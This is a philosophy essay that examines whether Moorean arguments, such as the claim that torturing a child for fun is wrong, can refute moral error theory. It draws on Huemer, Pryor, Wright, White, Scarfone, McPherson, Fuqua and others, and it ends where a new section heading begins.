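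## Testing whether the shift begs the question

An argument begs the question if it takes for granted what it is supposed to establish. Moorean shifts seem open to this charge, because someone who denies that anything is wrong has already denied that torturing a child for fun is wrong. P. F. Strawson wrote a dialogue about this in 1949, and Scarfone's thesis *The Trouble About Moral Facts* (2018) opens with part of it. A speaker called North wonders whether he can refute people who deny an objective moral order as Moore refuted those who denied the external world. He would tell them that they know very well that Brown did wrong in beating his wife. The other speaker, West, asks whether the trouble about moral facts isn't a trouble about knowing. If it is, North has assumed the moral knowledge that is in dispute.

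### Two versions of the complaint

Scarfone's *Using and Abusing Moorean Arguments* (2021) quotes several later critics. Joyce calls Moorean epistemology "an affront to the admirably anti-dogmatic tradition of post-Cartesian Western philosophy" and thinks embracing radical scepticism would be better. BonJour objects that the approach rules out even fairly weak forms of scepticism before inquiry has begun, which he calls "both question-begging and dogmatic".

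Dogmatism and begging the question are different faults. A dogmatist keeps a belief whatever the evidence. Kelly's view that people can know in advance that a sceptical argument will fail invites the charge of dogmatism, but Sampson's does not, since he allows that a revisionary argument could have the better premises. Weighing probabilities is not dogmatic either. In the worked example, the probability of a moral premise fell from 0.7 to below 0.5 once the person took the sceptic's argument into account.

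The charge of begging the question is harder to answer. One response is that everyone has to beg the question somewhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* describes three ways to begin a theory of knowledge. Particularists start from examples of things people know and work out the criteria for knowledge from them. Methodists start from criteria and use them to work out what people know. Sceptics say that without either starting point nobody can know anything. Chisholm thought that nobody could choose between these views without arguing in a circle or begging the question. If so, BonJour's complaint applies to his own starting point as much as to Moore's. But this shows only that Mooreans are not alone in begging the question, and a sceptic can still ask why anyone should start where they do.

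### Huemer's symmetry and Sampson's comparison

In *Ethical Intuitionism*, Huemer replies that the charge of begging the question favours whichever argument comes first. If the nihilist speaks first, the realist's premise that enjoyment is better than excruciating pain seems to beg the question, because it contradicts the nihilist's conclusion. But the nihilist's premises seem to beg the question if the realist speaks first, because together they contradict the realist's conclusion. Huemer therefore decides between the arguments by comparing how plausible their premises are.

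A nihilist could object that the two arguments are not quite symmetrical. A realist can accept either of the nihilist's premises as long as she rejects the other, and many realists do. But no nihilist can accept the Moorean's one substantive premise. The nihilist therefore seems to argue from common ground in a way that the Moorean does not.

This difference is less important than it looks, because a Moorean can split her premise in two:

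1. Any act that causes agony purely for someone's amusement is wrong.
2. Torturing a child for fun causes agony purely for someone's amusement.

Nihilists accept the second of these, and the first does not by itself imply that anything is wrong, because it does not say that any act fits the description. So neither premise alone contradicts nihilism, yet the argument is no better than before. If restating a premise can remove the supposed fault, the fault cannot lie in the argument's form and must concern a person's reasons for the premises.

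Sampson answers the charge by describing the shift as an invitation to compare how plausible the two arguments' premises are. Arguments cannot go on for ever, so each must end in premises that have only their own plausibility to support them. The Moorean asks to see the sceptic's basic premises and offers her own. Sampson concludes that there is "no question to be begged", because neither side gains an advantage by going first.

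This is a good answer to a person who is deciding what to believe. It would be strange to forbid her to consider how plausible it is that torture is wrong when she is deciding whether to accept a theory that denies it. But a convinced error theorist can also compare the premises and find his own more plausible, and he will have learned nothing from the Moorean. Huemer and Sampson are therefore offering a reason not to be persuaded by someone else's proof, whereas Moore offered his hands as a proof.

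### A justified argument and a persuasive one

McPherson says that a Moorean argument might succeed at "offense" or "defense". It succeeds at offense if it gives a sceptic reason to abandon scepticism, and Kelly thinks Moore's argument can do this. It succeeds at defense if it helps to justify the believer's own belief. In a 2004 paper on what is wrong with Moore's argument, Pryor says that Moore's argument can succeed at defense but is ineffective against a sceptic.

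Suppose Anna and Ben look at a wall that looks red. Anna has no suspicions about the lighting. Ben suspects, for no good reason, that the wall is white and has a red light shining on it. Someone gives them this argument: the wall is red, so it is not a white wall under a red light. On Pryor's view, the way the wall looks justifies Anna in believing the premise, and she can go on to accept the conclusion. Ben may have the same justification, because a groundless suspicion does not destroy it. But as long as he suspects the lighting, he cannot reasonably rely on how the wall looks, so the argument cannot rid him of his suspicion.

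An error theorist to whom torture still seems wrong may be in Ben's position. If his arguments for error theory are poor, he may have justification for believing that torture is wrong, but he cannot reasonably use that justification while he remains convinced that nothing is wrong. Showing him a mistake in his argument from queerness might help, but repeating that torture is wrong will not.

However, if Ben has a good reason for his suspicion, he no longer has the justification that Anna has. Anna would also lose hers if she learned that the electrician had just fitted red bulbs. So although Pryor's distinction means that the Moorean need not persuade a sceptic, she must still ask whether the sceptic is right. A person who has heard a serious argument for error theory cannot assume that she still has the kind of justification Anna had before learning about the bulbs.

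The shift may also persuade people who are neither believers nor sceptics. Someone who has just read Mackie and cannot see what is wrong with his argument may not have noticed that it conflicts with something she finds far more credible. Pointing out the conflict gives her a reason to reject the argument. She has no settled doubt to overcome, which is probably why the shift works better in a classroom than in a debate with an error theorist.

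### Transmission failure

Crispin Wright and Martin Davies have made the charge of circularity more precise. They ask whether an argument can pass the justification for its premises on to its conclusion. One of Wright's examples concerns football. A spectator sees a player put the ball in the net and hears the crowd roar. She reasons:

1. That was a goal.
2. If that was a goal, a football match is taking place.
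3. So a football match is taking place.

The premises are true and she is justified in believing them. But suppose she had wondered whether the players were actors filming a scene. What she saw would have looked the same on a film set, so it justifies her in believing that there was a goal only if she already has reason to believe that this is a real match. The argument cannot give her that reason, a problem philosophers call transmission failure.

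Fuqua stresses that transmission can fail even if a person justifiably believes the premises, deduces the conclusion correctly and comes to believe it for that reason. This distinguishes transmission from closure, a more familiar principle that Scarfone thinks lies behind most Moorean arguments. On Scarfone's version of closure, if a person is justified in believing one thing and knows that it entails another, then other things being equal she is justified in believing the other. The spectator satisfies this principle, since she is justified in believing both that there was a goal and that there is a match. But her justification for believing in the match comes from her ticket and the fixture list. Closure alone therefore does not show that a Moorean shift gives anyone new justification for rejecting scepticism. Scarfone takes a further step in treating closure as explaining how justification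 passes from the moral claim to the denial of error theory.

A sceptic can say that the shift about torture is like the argument about the goal. The fact that torture seems wrong justifies believing that it is wrong only if one already has reason to think there are moral facts, just as a ball in the net is evidence of a goal only during a match. If that is right, nobody can use the wrongness of torture to learn that there are moral facts.

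A Moorean can deny that the cases are alike. Nothing counts as a goal outside an organised game, and people cannot recognise one without knowing something about the game. Children, however, seem to recognise that cruelty is wrong before they have any view about whether there are moral facts. This shows that people can recognise that cruelty is wrong without first *believing* in moral facts. They may still need *justification* for believing in them, since a person can have justification for a claim she has never considered.

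As Fuqua allows, a Moorean could also accept the sceptic's point that Moore's proof suffers from transmission failure, and so does not justify anyone in rejecting scepticism. She could still hold that people have independent justification for rejecting it, which might come from their total evidence, the past success of their faculties, or a default entitlement (a right to take something for granted without evidence for it).

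This works for football because the spectator's ticket does not depend on anything she sees on the pitch. It is harder to find an equivalent of the ticket for morality. If every moral appearance needs independent support from the claim that there are moral facts, then other moral appearances cannot provide that support, however many there are and however well they fit together. The Moorean would need a non-moral argument for moral facts or a default entitlement to believe in them. The entitlement would suit her, but she would have to explain why people may take moral facts for granted but not, for example, the astrological influence of the planets. A Moorean who accepts transmission failure therefore avoids the charge of circularity but has more to defend.

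### White's objection

Many philosophers call views like phenomenal conservatism "dogmatism". In *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006), Roger White used probability to argue against such views. His objection concerns perception, but it is easy to adapt to morality.

Suppose someone has not yet thought about whether torture seems wrong to her, and suppose there are only three possibilities: torture is wrong; nothing is wrong but torture seems wrong; or nothing is wrong and torture does not seem wrong. She gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. She also thinks that if torture is wrong, it will seem wrong to her with probability 0.95. Then she thinks about it, and it does seem wrong. To update her probabilities, she multiplies each by the probability that torture would seem wrong if that possibility were true, then divides each product by the sum of all three.

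| | Before | Probability that torture would seem wrong | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture is wrong | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.665 | 0.665 ÷ 0.865 ≈ 0.77 |
| Nothing is wrong, but torture seems wrong | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 ÷ 0.865 ≈ 0.23 |
| Nothing is wrong, and torture does not seem wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.865 | 1 |

The appearance has made it more probable that torture is wrong, as a phenomenal conservative would expect, but also that nothing is wrong and torture merely seems to be. Both became more probable only because the appearance eliminated the possibility that torture would not seem wrong. This helps a Moorean little, because error theorists agree that torture seems wrong, and nobody defends the version of error theory that the appearance has eliminated.

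The same thing happens whatever numbers she starts with. The hypothesis that torture merely seems wrong entails that it will seem wrong, so finding that it does cannot count against that hypothesis. If she is justified in rejecting it afterwards, her justification must come from something other than the appearance.

There is also a limit on how confident the appearance can make her. If torture is wrong, it does not merely seem wrong, so the probability that torture is wrong can never exceed the probability that the sceptical hypothesis is false. Here the latter starts at 0.8 and drops to about 0.77. To end up 0.99 confident that torture is wrong, as in the earlier worked example, she would have to start by giving the sceptical hypothesis a probability below 0.01. A Moorean who claims to be that confident cannot say that her confidence comes entirely from how wrong torture seems.

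One reply open to phenomenal conservatives is to accept that people have some justification for rejecting sceptical hypotheses before they have any appearances. They can then still say that a person with an undefeated appearance always has some justification. But Huemer's principle says that she *thereby* has it, and on this reply the appearance seems to justify her belief only with the help of the prior justification. This reply is close to the view of Mooreans who accept transmission failure, and it has the same trouble explaining where the prior justification comes from.

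Others question the starting probabilities. It is hard to imagine someone who has precise opinions about whether torture is wrong but no idea how it seems to her. Perhaps people start without definite probabilities and get their first ones from appearances. Brian Weatherson defends dogmatism along these lines. Replacing each probability with a range is not enough, however, because under the usual updating rule every number in the range for the sceptical hypothesis would still stay the same or rise. The defender also has to reject that rule, which is a lot to give up for this principle.

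A third reply is that the calculation uses the wrong evidence. It treats the person as learning a fact about her own mind, that torture seems wrong to her. According to phenomenal conservatism, the appearance directly justifies her in believing that torture is wrong, without an inference from that fact, and if torture is wrong, the sceptical hypothesis is false. This may be right for someone who is thinking only about the child. It is less convincing for someone who has met a sceptic, because she knows that torture seems wrong to her and that it would seem wrong even if the sceptic's hypothesis were true. Moretti's argument about reflecting on appearances raises the same difficulty without using probabilities.

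White's objection does not show that the person in the example should become a sceptic, since she still thinks it more than three times as probable that torture is wrong as that it merely seems wrong. She avoids scepticism because she thought the sceptical hypothesis improbable to begin with. The shift can survive the objection if that initial judgment is reasonable, but the judgment needs its own defence.

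### Scarfone's argument

Scarfone accepts, as phenomenal conservatives do, that appearances give moral claims some support until something defeats it. He calls this presumptive support and compares it to the presumption of innocence. The defence does not have to prove innocence at the start of a trial, but once the prosecution has presented strong evidence, it would be absurd for the defence to reply only by citing the presumption.

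Scarfone thinks Mooreans do something similar. "Some things are wrong" has presumptive support when nobody has questioned it. When a Moorean replies to an error theorist by saying "*but* some things are wrong", the words are almost the same, but the claim now needs what Scarfone calls dialogical support. A person has this support for a claim if it appears true to them and they have no reason to suspect that any sceptical alternative someone has actually argued for is true. The error theorist has attacked the appearance, so the Moorean cannot simply appeal to it again. Scarfone thinks comparing confidence does not help either, because the error theorist has questioned that confidence too.

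The obvious worry is that this would also prevent people from answering Zeno by pointing out that cars move. Scarfone replies that Zeno never explained why things seem to move if they do not, whereas Mackie, Joyce, Olson and Streumer all try to explain why people mistakenly believe in moral facts. He says Moorean arguments do especially badly against a sceptic who also explains the error. He concludes that Mooreans have not provided the further support they need, and he doubts that they can, but he does not conclude that nobody can be justified in believing that some things are wrong.

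The comparison with a trial helps Scarfone less than it seems to. The presumption of innocence is a rule about who has to prove what, not evidence that the accused is innocent. If appearances justify beliefs, they are more like an alibi. The defence may remind the court of an alibi after the prosecution has spoken, and the jury should weigh it against the other evidence. Scarfone notes that appearances and legal rules establish presumptions in different ways, but treats the difference as unimportant.

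Scarfone's account of Zeno also gives too much weight to whether the sceptic has an explanation. Suppose a modern follower of Zeno adds that the brain joins up a series of still scenes, as it does at the cinema. He has explained why things would seem to move even if they did not, but nobody should be much less sure that cars move. The explanation describes how people could be wrong without giving a reason to think they are. Scarfone could answer that there is better evidence that evolution shaped moral beliefs than that all motion is like a film. That is a fair answer, but it makes the quality of the explanation decisive, and a Moorean can dispute that.

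### Whether answering a defeater changes what a belief rests on

Scarfone assumes that a belief needs a new kind of support once someone has challenged it. Ballantyne and Thurow's *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* (2013) suggests otherwise, in reply to an argument by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks psychological research shows that a large share of moral beliefs are false, as Hermann (2017) explains in *Sinnott-Armstrong's Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism*. An informed person should therefore regard any particular moral belief as probably unreliable unless she has special evidence that it belongs to a more reliable group. He compares her to someone who buys a glass of wine in California knowing only that 60 per cent of the wine sold there is Californian, and who should put the probability that hers is Californian at 0.6 until she learns more. Her moral belief is unjustified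 without special evidence, and if she has some, her justification depends on an inference from it. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that no informed adult is justified in a moral belief without inference.

Ballantyne and Thurow reject this argument's assumption about defeat. In a standard example, a woman in a factory sees a widget that looks red. Someone tells her that a red light is shining on it, and she then learns that this is untrue. She needs the second piece of information to go on reasonably believing that the widget is red. But the widget's looking red still justifies her belief, as it did before anyone mentioned the light. On this view, answering a defeater preserves the original justification rather than replacing it. Fuqua applies the idea to a woman who believes without inference that recreational genocide is wrong. When she hears an objection and answers it, her belief does not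 come to rest on her answer.

If this is right, a Moorean who has answered the error theorist can rely on the same appearance as before to say that torture is wrong, without a new argument for that claim. Scarfone's demand for dialogical support then amounts to a legitimate demand that she answer the error theorist's challenge.

Schwind (2019), in *Do Psychological Defeaters Undermine Foundationalism in Moral Epistemology?*, thinks that the reply works only for weak defeaters. A defeater's strength depends partly on how trustworthy its source is and how plausible it is in itself. Schwind points out that the warning in Ballantyne and Thurow's version of the factory example comes from a less credible source than in other versions, where it comes from the shop superintendent or the factory owner. Schwind argues that when a defeater is robust, the answer to it becomes part of what justifies the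 belief. Whether Sinnott-Armstrong's defeaters are weak or robust is an open question.

Even if Schwind is right, the appearance still counts towards justification. Suppose the owner says that the light is red and an electrician then shows that it is white. The woman's justification may then include the electrician's evidence, but it would be odd to say that it no longer includes how the widget looks. Schwind also thinks that intuitionists can allow such answers to be part of the justification for a moral belief, as long as the answers do not entail moral claims. That is enough for a Moorean, who need not claim that her belief is free of inference.

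The kind of defeater determines what a Moorean may use in her reply. Mackie's argument from queerness is a rebutting defeater and does not challenge how people came to think that torture is wrong. That belief therefore keeps whatever credibility it already had, and she can weigh it against the argument's premises without begging the question, even if she cannot say which premise is false.

The shift runs into difficulty with undercutting defeaters, such as an explanation of why torture would seem wrong even if it were not. If someone says that a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, we cannot answer them by reading it, inferring that the temperature is 20 degrees, and concluding that the thermometer works. *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* raises a similar worry about realists who rely on a moral belief to answer a challenge to the reliability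 of moral beliefs.

Fuqua would repeat the shift against the debunker's explanation, arguing that the claim that recreational genocide is wrong is more credible than the debunker's premises. But those premises can be true even if genocide is wrong, because a belief can be both true and unjustified. To contradict them, the Moorean needs the premise that people are *justified* in believing that genocide is wrong, which the debunker has given a reason to doubt. The Moorean can still argue that the debunker's premises are weak, provided her reasons do not depend on the appearance those premises call into question.

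## Comparing moral certainties with ordinary ones

In *A Defence of Common Sense*, Moore listed beliefs he regarded as common sense, and McPherson points out that none was about ethics. Earlier philosophers of common sense had included moral truths. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, counted it as common sense that some conduct deserves praise and some deserves blame. Bambrough also treated moral truths as common sense, so he found it inconsistent to accept Moore's argument about hands but reject his own argument about morality.

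If Bambrough was right, anyone who accepts "I have hands" as an answer to scepticism about the external world must also accept "torturing a child for fun is wrong" as an answer to error theory. The two arguments have the same form, but the strength of each depends on how well its Moorean premise is supported. If the claim about hands has better support than the claim about torture, a person can consistently accept the first argument and reject the second.

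### McPherson's five indicators

McPherson thinks Moore's argument gets its force from indirect evidence. If two friends get different answers when working out their shares of a restaurant bill, and both know that one of them is much better at arithmetic, they can reasonably accept her answer without checking the sums. Likewise, a person can have good reason to think one claim is better supported than another before finding a mistake in anyone's argument. She does not have to state the indirect evidence, as long as she is sensitive to it.

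He proposes five indicators of how well supported a Moorean premise is compared with the theory that contradicts it:

1. how confident people are of the premise, compared with the theory;
2. how many people without philosophical training accept the theory;
3. how much people would have to reorganise their beliefs if they accepted the theory;
4. how well the premise and the theory fit with our best methods of inquiry;
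5. how vulnerable the premise is to debunking explanations.

Confidence counts because nobody could live a normal life without some trust in their own judgment. Other people's opinions count because it would be conceited to assume, for no special reason, that their judgment is much worse than one's own. McPherson measures how much people would have to reorganise their beliefs by the variety of the beliefs affected as well as their number. Someone who stopped believing in other minds would have to give up a huge number of beliefs about one kind of thing, while someone who stopped believing in the external world would have to change her mind about almost everything. The "best methods of inquiry" include everyday ways of gathering evidence, settled views about which procedures are reliable, and successful sciences such as physics.

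A debunking explanation accounts for why a claim seems true in a way that gives people reason to doubt it. McPherson's example is someone who tries to refute an error theory about beauty with the premise "I am very beautiful". The premise is a poor choice, partly because people tend to overrate their own attractive qualities. "Some sunsets are beautiful" does not have this problem. McPherson counts a premise as vulnerable only if it has a credible debunking explanation, meaning one with something in its favour. A merely imagined explanation does not count, but an explanation can be credible before anyone is justified in believing it.

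### Hands and torture

The claim "I have hands" does extremely well on these indicators. People are surer of it than of any sceptic's premises, and hardly anyone outside philosophy doubts the external world, apart from mystics and the insane. Giving up belief in the external world would upset nearly all of a person's factual beliefs and undermine the sciences that describe that world. McPherson calls the fifth indicator a draw, because neither the claim about hands nor the best sceptical premises are especially vulnerable to debunking. The suggestion that everyone is a brain in a vat, for example, is not a credible explanation of why people think they have hands, because there is no specific evidence for it.

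McPherson is also very confident that torturing a child for fun is wrong, and accepts that few would disagree. But he says that every ethics teacher meets students who find error theory attractive before they have studied any philosophy. Many people regard such views as clear-eyed realism. He also worries that people's agreement about this question may be an accident, since they disagree about so many other moral questions.

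A Moorean might reply that students who like error theory are usually confused. McPherson answers that students with correct views often defend them badly too. He adds that Mooreans in particular should not insist on a good defence, since they defend ordinary people who cannot answer a clever sceptic.

He thinks error theory would require sweeping changes to people's moral beliefs but very few to their other beliefs. A person who stopped believing in the external world would also lose much of her moral knowledge. She would no longer know that slavery in the American South was wrong, for example, because she would no longer believe that it had happened. An error theorist would still know that it had happened and how much the slaves had suffered. She could also still have reasons to act that come from her own aims, since an error theory about morality alone does not rule these out. McPherson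 notes an exception. On some Kantian views, all practical reasoning presupposes moral requirements, so error theory would spread to every reason for action, though it would still not undermine perception, induction or physics.

McPherson considers debunking "perhaps the most profound problem" for the moral argument. Philosophers and psychologists have traced moral beliefs to people's ways of life, their emotions, their self-interest and the influence of powerful groups. McPherson finds several of these explanations credible, though he doesn't claim that any is correct, and he says that nothing comparable threatens the belief that one has hands.

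### The brick

McPherson uses two further cases to find out how far a Moorean argument can fall short of Moore's own and still succeed. In the first, someone hears about atomic theory for the first time, raps on a brick and argues:

1. If physics is right, this brick is not solid and consists mostly of empty space.
2. This brick is as solid as could be.
3. So physics is wrong.

This argument obviously fails, even though the speaker is confident of the second premise and nearly everyone at the time would have agreed. Accepting the physics changes only people's views about solidity, and the physics rests on experimental methods that have earned more trust than untrained impressions. There is also a good debunking explanation, which is that people confuse being solid with having no visible holes.

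The example shows that people cannot identify secure premises just by how obvious they are. Someone in the seventeenth century who knew nothing of atomic theory might reasonably have treated the solidity of a brick as beyond question. The example also shows that a premise can be good enough to answer one argument but not another. The brick's solidity might have been a good answer to a weak metaphysical argument.

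The brick example shows that Moorean arguments can fail, but it threatens the claim about torture less than it may seem to, because atomic theory has such strong support. Fuqua notes that most Mooreans let science overturn common sense and claim only that philosophy cannot. He reports Kelly's explanation of the difference, which is that a scientific theory can make predictions and gain support when they come true. Mackie's premise in the argument from queerness, that nothing is objectively prescriptive, has no record of successful predictions.

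### The table

McPherson's other case has a philosophical theory as its target. Mereological nihilism is the view that the only material objects are simples, which are objects without parts. (Mereology is the study of parts and wholes.) A Moorean might answer:

1. If mereological nihilism is true, nothing with parts exists.
2. This table exists and has parts, since its legs come off.
3. So mereological nihilism is false.

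McPherson finds this an unsatisfactory answer to a serious argument for mereological nihilism, even for someone who accepts Moore's argument about hands. The theory contradicts a vast number of beliefs, but they can all be repaired in the same simple way. Wherever someone believed that there was a table, she can believe instead that there are simples arranged in the shape of a table. She can do the same for chairs and mountains, and keep her other beliefs much as they were.

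The premise about the table is also open to debunking, because people may be mistaken about exactly what they are sure of. They are confident that there is a table in front of them rather than nothing, or a disguised Martian. But few have considered whether there is a table in addition to the simples, and some philosophers doubt that the two descriptions really differ.

On McPherson's assessment, the table and torture cases look very similar:

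| | Hands | Brick | Table | Torture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the premise | Very high | High at the time | High | Very high |
| Untrained support for the rival theory | Almost none | Little at the time | Little | Some |
| Beliefs that would have to change | Nearly all | Only those about solidity | Very many, but by a simple recipe | All moral beliefs, few others |
| Threat to our best methods | Severe | None, since they support the theory | Little | Little |
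| Vulnerability of the premise to debunking | Low | High | High | High |

If the argument about the table fails because of this pattern, he reasons, the argument about torture probably fails too.

One weakness of this reasoning is that philosophers disagree about whether the argument about the table fails. Doulas and Welchance, in *Against Philosophical Proofs Against Common Sense*, say that the reply to Zeno arguably works for tables as well as for motion. Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, also defends common sense against theories that revise our views about what exists. But Sider (2013), in *Against Parthood*, defends mereological nihilism and denies that it is absurd, and Osborne (2016) describes debunking arguments against common-sense views about which objects there are. Common sense accepts trees and dogs but not "trogs", single objects each made up of a tree and a dog,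 which raises the question of why anyone should trust it to make that distinction. McPherson admits that a few people have told him they think the argument about the table succeeds. If they are right, he says, his indicators give a more hopeful result for ethics, other things being equal.

The comparison is also unfair to the claim about torture, because morality has no equally good recipe for replacing rejected claims. Someone who comes to believe in simples instead of tables will still put her cup down in the same place, for much the same reason. An error theorist who replaces "torture is wrong" with "torture causes agony and nearly everyone condemns it" may still hate torture, but she can no longer think that a torturer who enjoys it and does not care who condemns him is making a moral mistake. Losing that thought is a bigger change than any the mereological nihilist asks for, even though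 neither requires a change to physics. The claim about torture therefore does somewhat better than the claim about the table on McPherson's third indicator, but still much worse than the claim about hands.

### Confidence that torture is wrong rather than permissible

McPherson suggests that he may be certain only that torture is wrong *rather than* permissible. This would make moral confidence contrastive, like confidence about tables. Such confidence is no evidence against error theory, because it leaves out a third possibility, that torture is neither wrong nor permissible.

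McPherson may well be right about people who have never heard of error theory, but his suggestion is harder to believe about people who understand it. Sampson says that every error theorist he has met agrees that the wrongness of torture and murder is, at least initially, exceedingly plausible. These people know what it would mean for an act to be neither wrong nor permissible, and torture still seems wrong to them. A reader can test this on herself by imagining that the torturer's act has no moral status at all, like a rock falling on someone. If the act still seems wrong to her, her confidence is not merely contrastive. McPherson could answer that people are bad at keeping the third possibility in mind and slip back into denying that torture is permissible. The test is therefore not decisive, but it shows that his suggestion needs more evidence than the fact that he is sometimes tempted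 by it.

The suggestion also applies to hands. Contrastivists about knowledge say that a person knows that she has hands rather than stumps, but does not know that she has hands rather than images of hands fed to a brain in a vat. Fuqua points out that Mooreans reject this view. McPherson could say that moral confidence is still in a worse position, because error theory is a live hypothesis and the vat hypothesis is not. That may be so, but then the problem is the strength of the case for error theory, not the contrastive character of people's confidence.

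### Fuqua's five symmetries

Fuqua defends Bambrough's side. His main example is the claim that recreational genocide is wrong, and he thinks that it resembles "I have hands" in five ways:

1. Both claims are as plausible as any claim can be at the outset, and more plausible than the disputed principles that sceptics use.
2. Nobody needs special expertise to be justified in believing either of them, as they would for a claim in economics or neuroscience.
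3. People normally believe both without inferring them from anything.
4. Nearly everyone who considers either claim accepts it.
5. Both are so obvious that sane people take them for granted, seldom say them aloud and find it absurd to deny them.

Fuqua concludes that anyone who regards the claim about hands as immune to philosophical scepticism should regard the moral claim as immune too. Neither claim has to be immune to all evidence. He says moral beliefs might well lose their justification if someone discovered that the part of the mind that produces them was unreliable.

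Most of these similarities are real, but the claim that a brick is solid once had all five. It was highly plausible, people believed it without expertise or inference, nearly everyone took it for granted, and denying it would have sounded absurd. A claim can therefore have all five features and still be false. Fuqua can answer that science refuted this claim and that he promises immunity only from philosophy. But the claim that tables exist also has the five features, and its opponents are philosophers. He would have to say either that the Moorean argument about the table succeeds or that immunity requires more than these five features. The first answer is consistent with his position, but it commits him to dismissing a good deal of metaphysics along with error theory.

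The fifth similarity is also less close than he suggests. He says that people who profess to deny common-sense claims usually act as if they believed them. A sceptic about the external world who picks up a cup does seem to treat it as real. But an error theorist who refrains from torturing anyone may simply hate cruelty, so her behaviour does not show that she secretly believes torture is wrong.

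### Fuqua's replies to McPherson

Fuqua also answers McPherson point by point. On consensus, he says that almost everyone who is not a moral nihilist or a psychopath accepts that recreational genocide is wrong, or would if the question came up. People who give a relativist account of what makes this true still think it is true. This is a good answer to the worry that moral claims are generally controversial, because disagreement about taxation or euthanasia is weak evidence that people agree about genocide by accident. It does not answer McPherson's other point, that some people without training are drawn to error theory, because Fuqua leaves nihilists out of the count. He does cite relevant research by Beebe and Sackris, which suggests that people are most inclined to moral relativism in their teens and twenties and become less so later. Relativism is not error theory, but if the two follow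 a similar pattern, ethics teachers meet people at the age when their views are least typical.

On the reorganisation of beliefs, Fuqua says that people use moral beliefs to decide whom to punish, praise and blame, and that some error theorists want to abolish moral language altogether. If morality is connected with God, religious belief might suffer too. McPherson can accept nearly all of this. He agrees that error theory would require a very significant change to most people's beliefs, and claims only that scepticism about the external world would require a much larger one. Fuqua has shown that moral beliefs are important, but not that giving them up would disturb as many other kinds of belief as giving up belief in the external world would. Someone can also accept error theory and reject the proposal to abolish moral language.

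On methods of inquiry, Fuqua concedes that a person could stop believing that genocide is wrong without harming science. But the person would stop because of some argument, and that argument might do harm. Fuqua lists philosophers who think that evolutionary arguments against moral belief would also discredit belief in mathematics, science or philosophy. He also cites Cuneo, Vavova and Lemos for the view that moral reasons and reasons for belief are so closely linked that arguments against one tend to work against the other.

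This reply is effective against some error theorists. Olson accepts that his argument also rules out irreducible reasons for belief, so his theory threatens much more than morality, and by McPherson's own indicators the case against it is stronger. The reply is less effective against an error theorist who rejects only moral facts and has an argument that applies only to them. Fuqua's list does not rule out such an argument. Someone would have to check what each existing argument rules out besides moral facts.

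Fuqua says that debunking explanations matter only if they succeed. Clever sceptics have attacked every kind of knowledge, and nobody doubts the claim about hands because of their failed arguments. McPherson's point, however, does not require any debunking explanation to succeed, because one that is only fairly likely to be right is already a reason for some caution.

Suppose, for illustration, that the claim about torture would have a probability of 0.99 without a debunking explanation. Someone then proposes an explanation that has a 30 per cent chance of being right and would, if right, reduce the claim's probability to 0.5. The claim's probability is now 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.84. McPherson is right that this is a loss, and the claim about hands suffers no similar loss. But Fuqua is right that the size of the loss depends on how good the explanation is. In the earlier worked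 example, the moral premise had to start above about 0.74 to end up more likely true than false. A premise that starts at 0.84 meets that threshold, although it ends up at only about 0.66.

### How secure the moral premise has to be

Bambrough's charge of inconsistency fails because the claim about torture is more open to debunking than the claim about hands, and error theory is a less drastic revision than scepticism about the external world. A person can consistently accept Moore's argument and still doubt the moral one. Fuqua's replies reduce the difference between the two claims but do not eliminate it.

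However, a Moorean needs only a premise that is more credible than the premises of the arguments for error theory. Plenty of claims are less secure than "I have hands" but more secure than Olson's premise that irreducibly normative relations are queer. McPherson's indicators can obscure this because most of them compare the Moorean premise with the revisionary theory as a whole. Olson's premise itself does poorly on these indicators, since few people are highly confident of it, people without training have mostly never considered it, and no science establishes it.

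McPherson says that moral Moorean arguments may be good enough to answer relatively weak arguments for revision, and he thinks there are attractive non-Moorean replies to the standard arguments for error theory. He denies that a Moorean can dismiss every possible argument for error theory in advance, in the way that Kelly dismisses scepticism about the external world. If he is right, Mooreans have to examine each new argument for error theory.

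### Reflective equilibrium and the astrologer

Huemer's appeal to reflective equilibrium might avoid that work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. It begins with people's moral judgments and revises them only to make them fit together better, so it seems very unlikely to reject them all and end in nihilism.

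This is most plausible for what Rawls called narrow reflective equilibrium, in which a person only has to make her own judgments and principles consistent. Rawls preferred a wide version, in which she also considers every plausible conception of morality and the reasonable arguments about each. Norman Daniels, who defended the wide version, pointed out that consistency offers little reassurance if a person's original judgments came from bias, historical accident or ideology. But if she considers arguments about where judgments come from, she also has to consider the debunking explanations that error theorists offer. Huemer then cannot rely on the starting point alone to rule out nihilism.

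He could predict that people would hear those explanations and keep their moral beliefs anyway. Someone who has read several error theorists without being persuaded has some reason to expect that the next one will not persuade her. But this is a prediction about her psychology, and McPherson's committed astrologer could make the same prediction about himself. McPherson thinks the astrologer should still give up his beliefs, unless he has unusual and powerful misleading evidence.

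The example refutes the idea that a belief is safe if it belongs to a large body of beliefs that someone would never abandon. The size of the loss may still matter, since McPherson's own third indicator treats the extent of a revision as some reason against it. In the astrologer's case that reason is weak, because astrology is a small part of what anyone believes, and other evidence easily outweighs it. A moral believer would have to give up more of her beliefs, and it is less clear that the evidence against them is as good as the evidence against astrology.

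T. M. Scanlon has discussed how a follower of Rawls might distinguish morality from astrology. Rawls claimed our conception of justice does not presuppose anything controversial about the physical world or metaphysics. Astrology plainly does, since it depends on the planets influencing people's lives. If morality as a whole is like justice in this respect, error theorists are wrong about what moral claims commit people to. McPherson observes that this would be a good reply to error theory but not a Moorean one, because it identifies the false premise in the error theorist's argument.

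In *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* (2015), McPherson makes the more general criticism that reflective equilibrium is designed to describe people's moral sensibilities, and so does not explain how moral knowledge is possible, or show whether it is. A complete and consistent description of a moral outlook would not show that anything is morally wrong, just as a similar description of an astrologer's outlook would not show that the planets influence anyone. Mooreans can still use the method to organise their moral beliefs, but they need some other reason to think the judgments they start from are credible.

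## Answering explanations of why moral claims merely seem true

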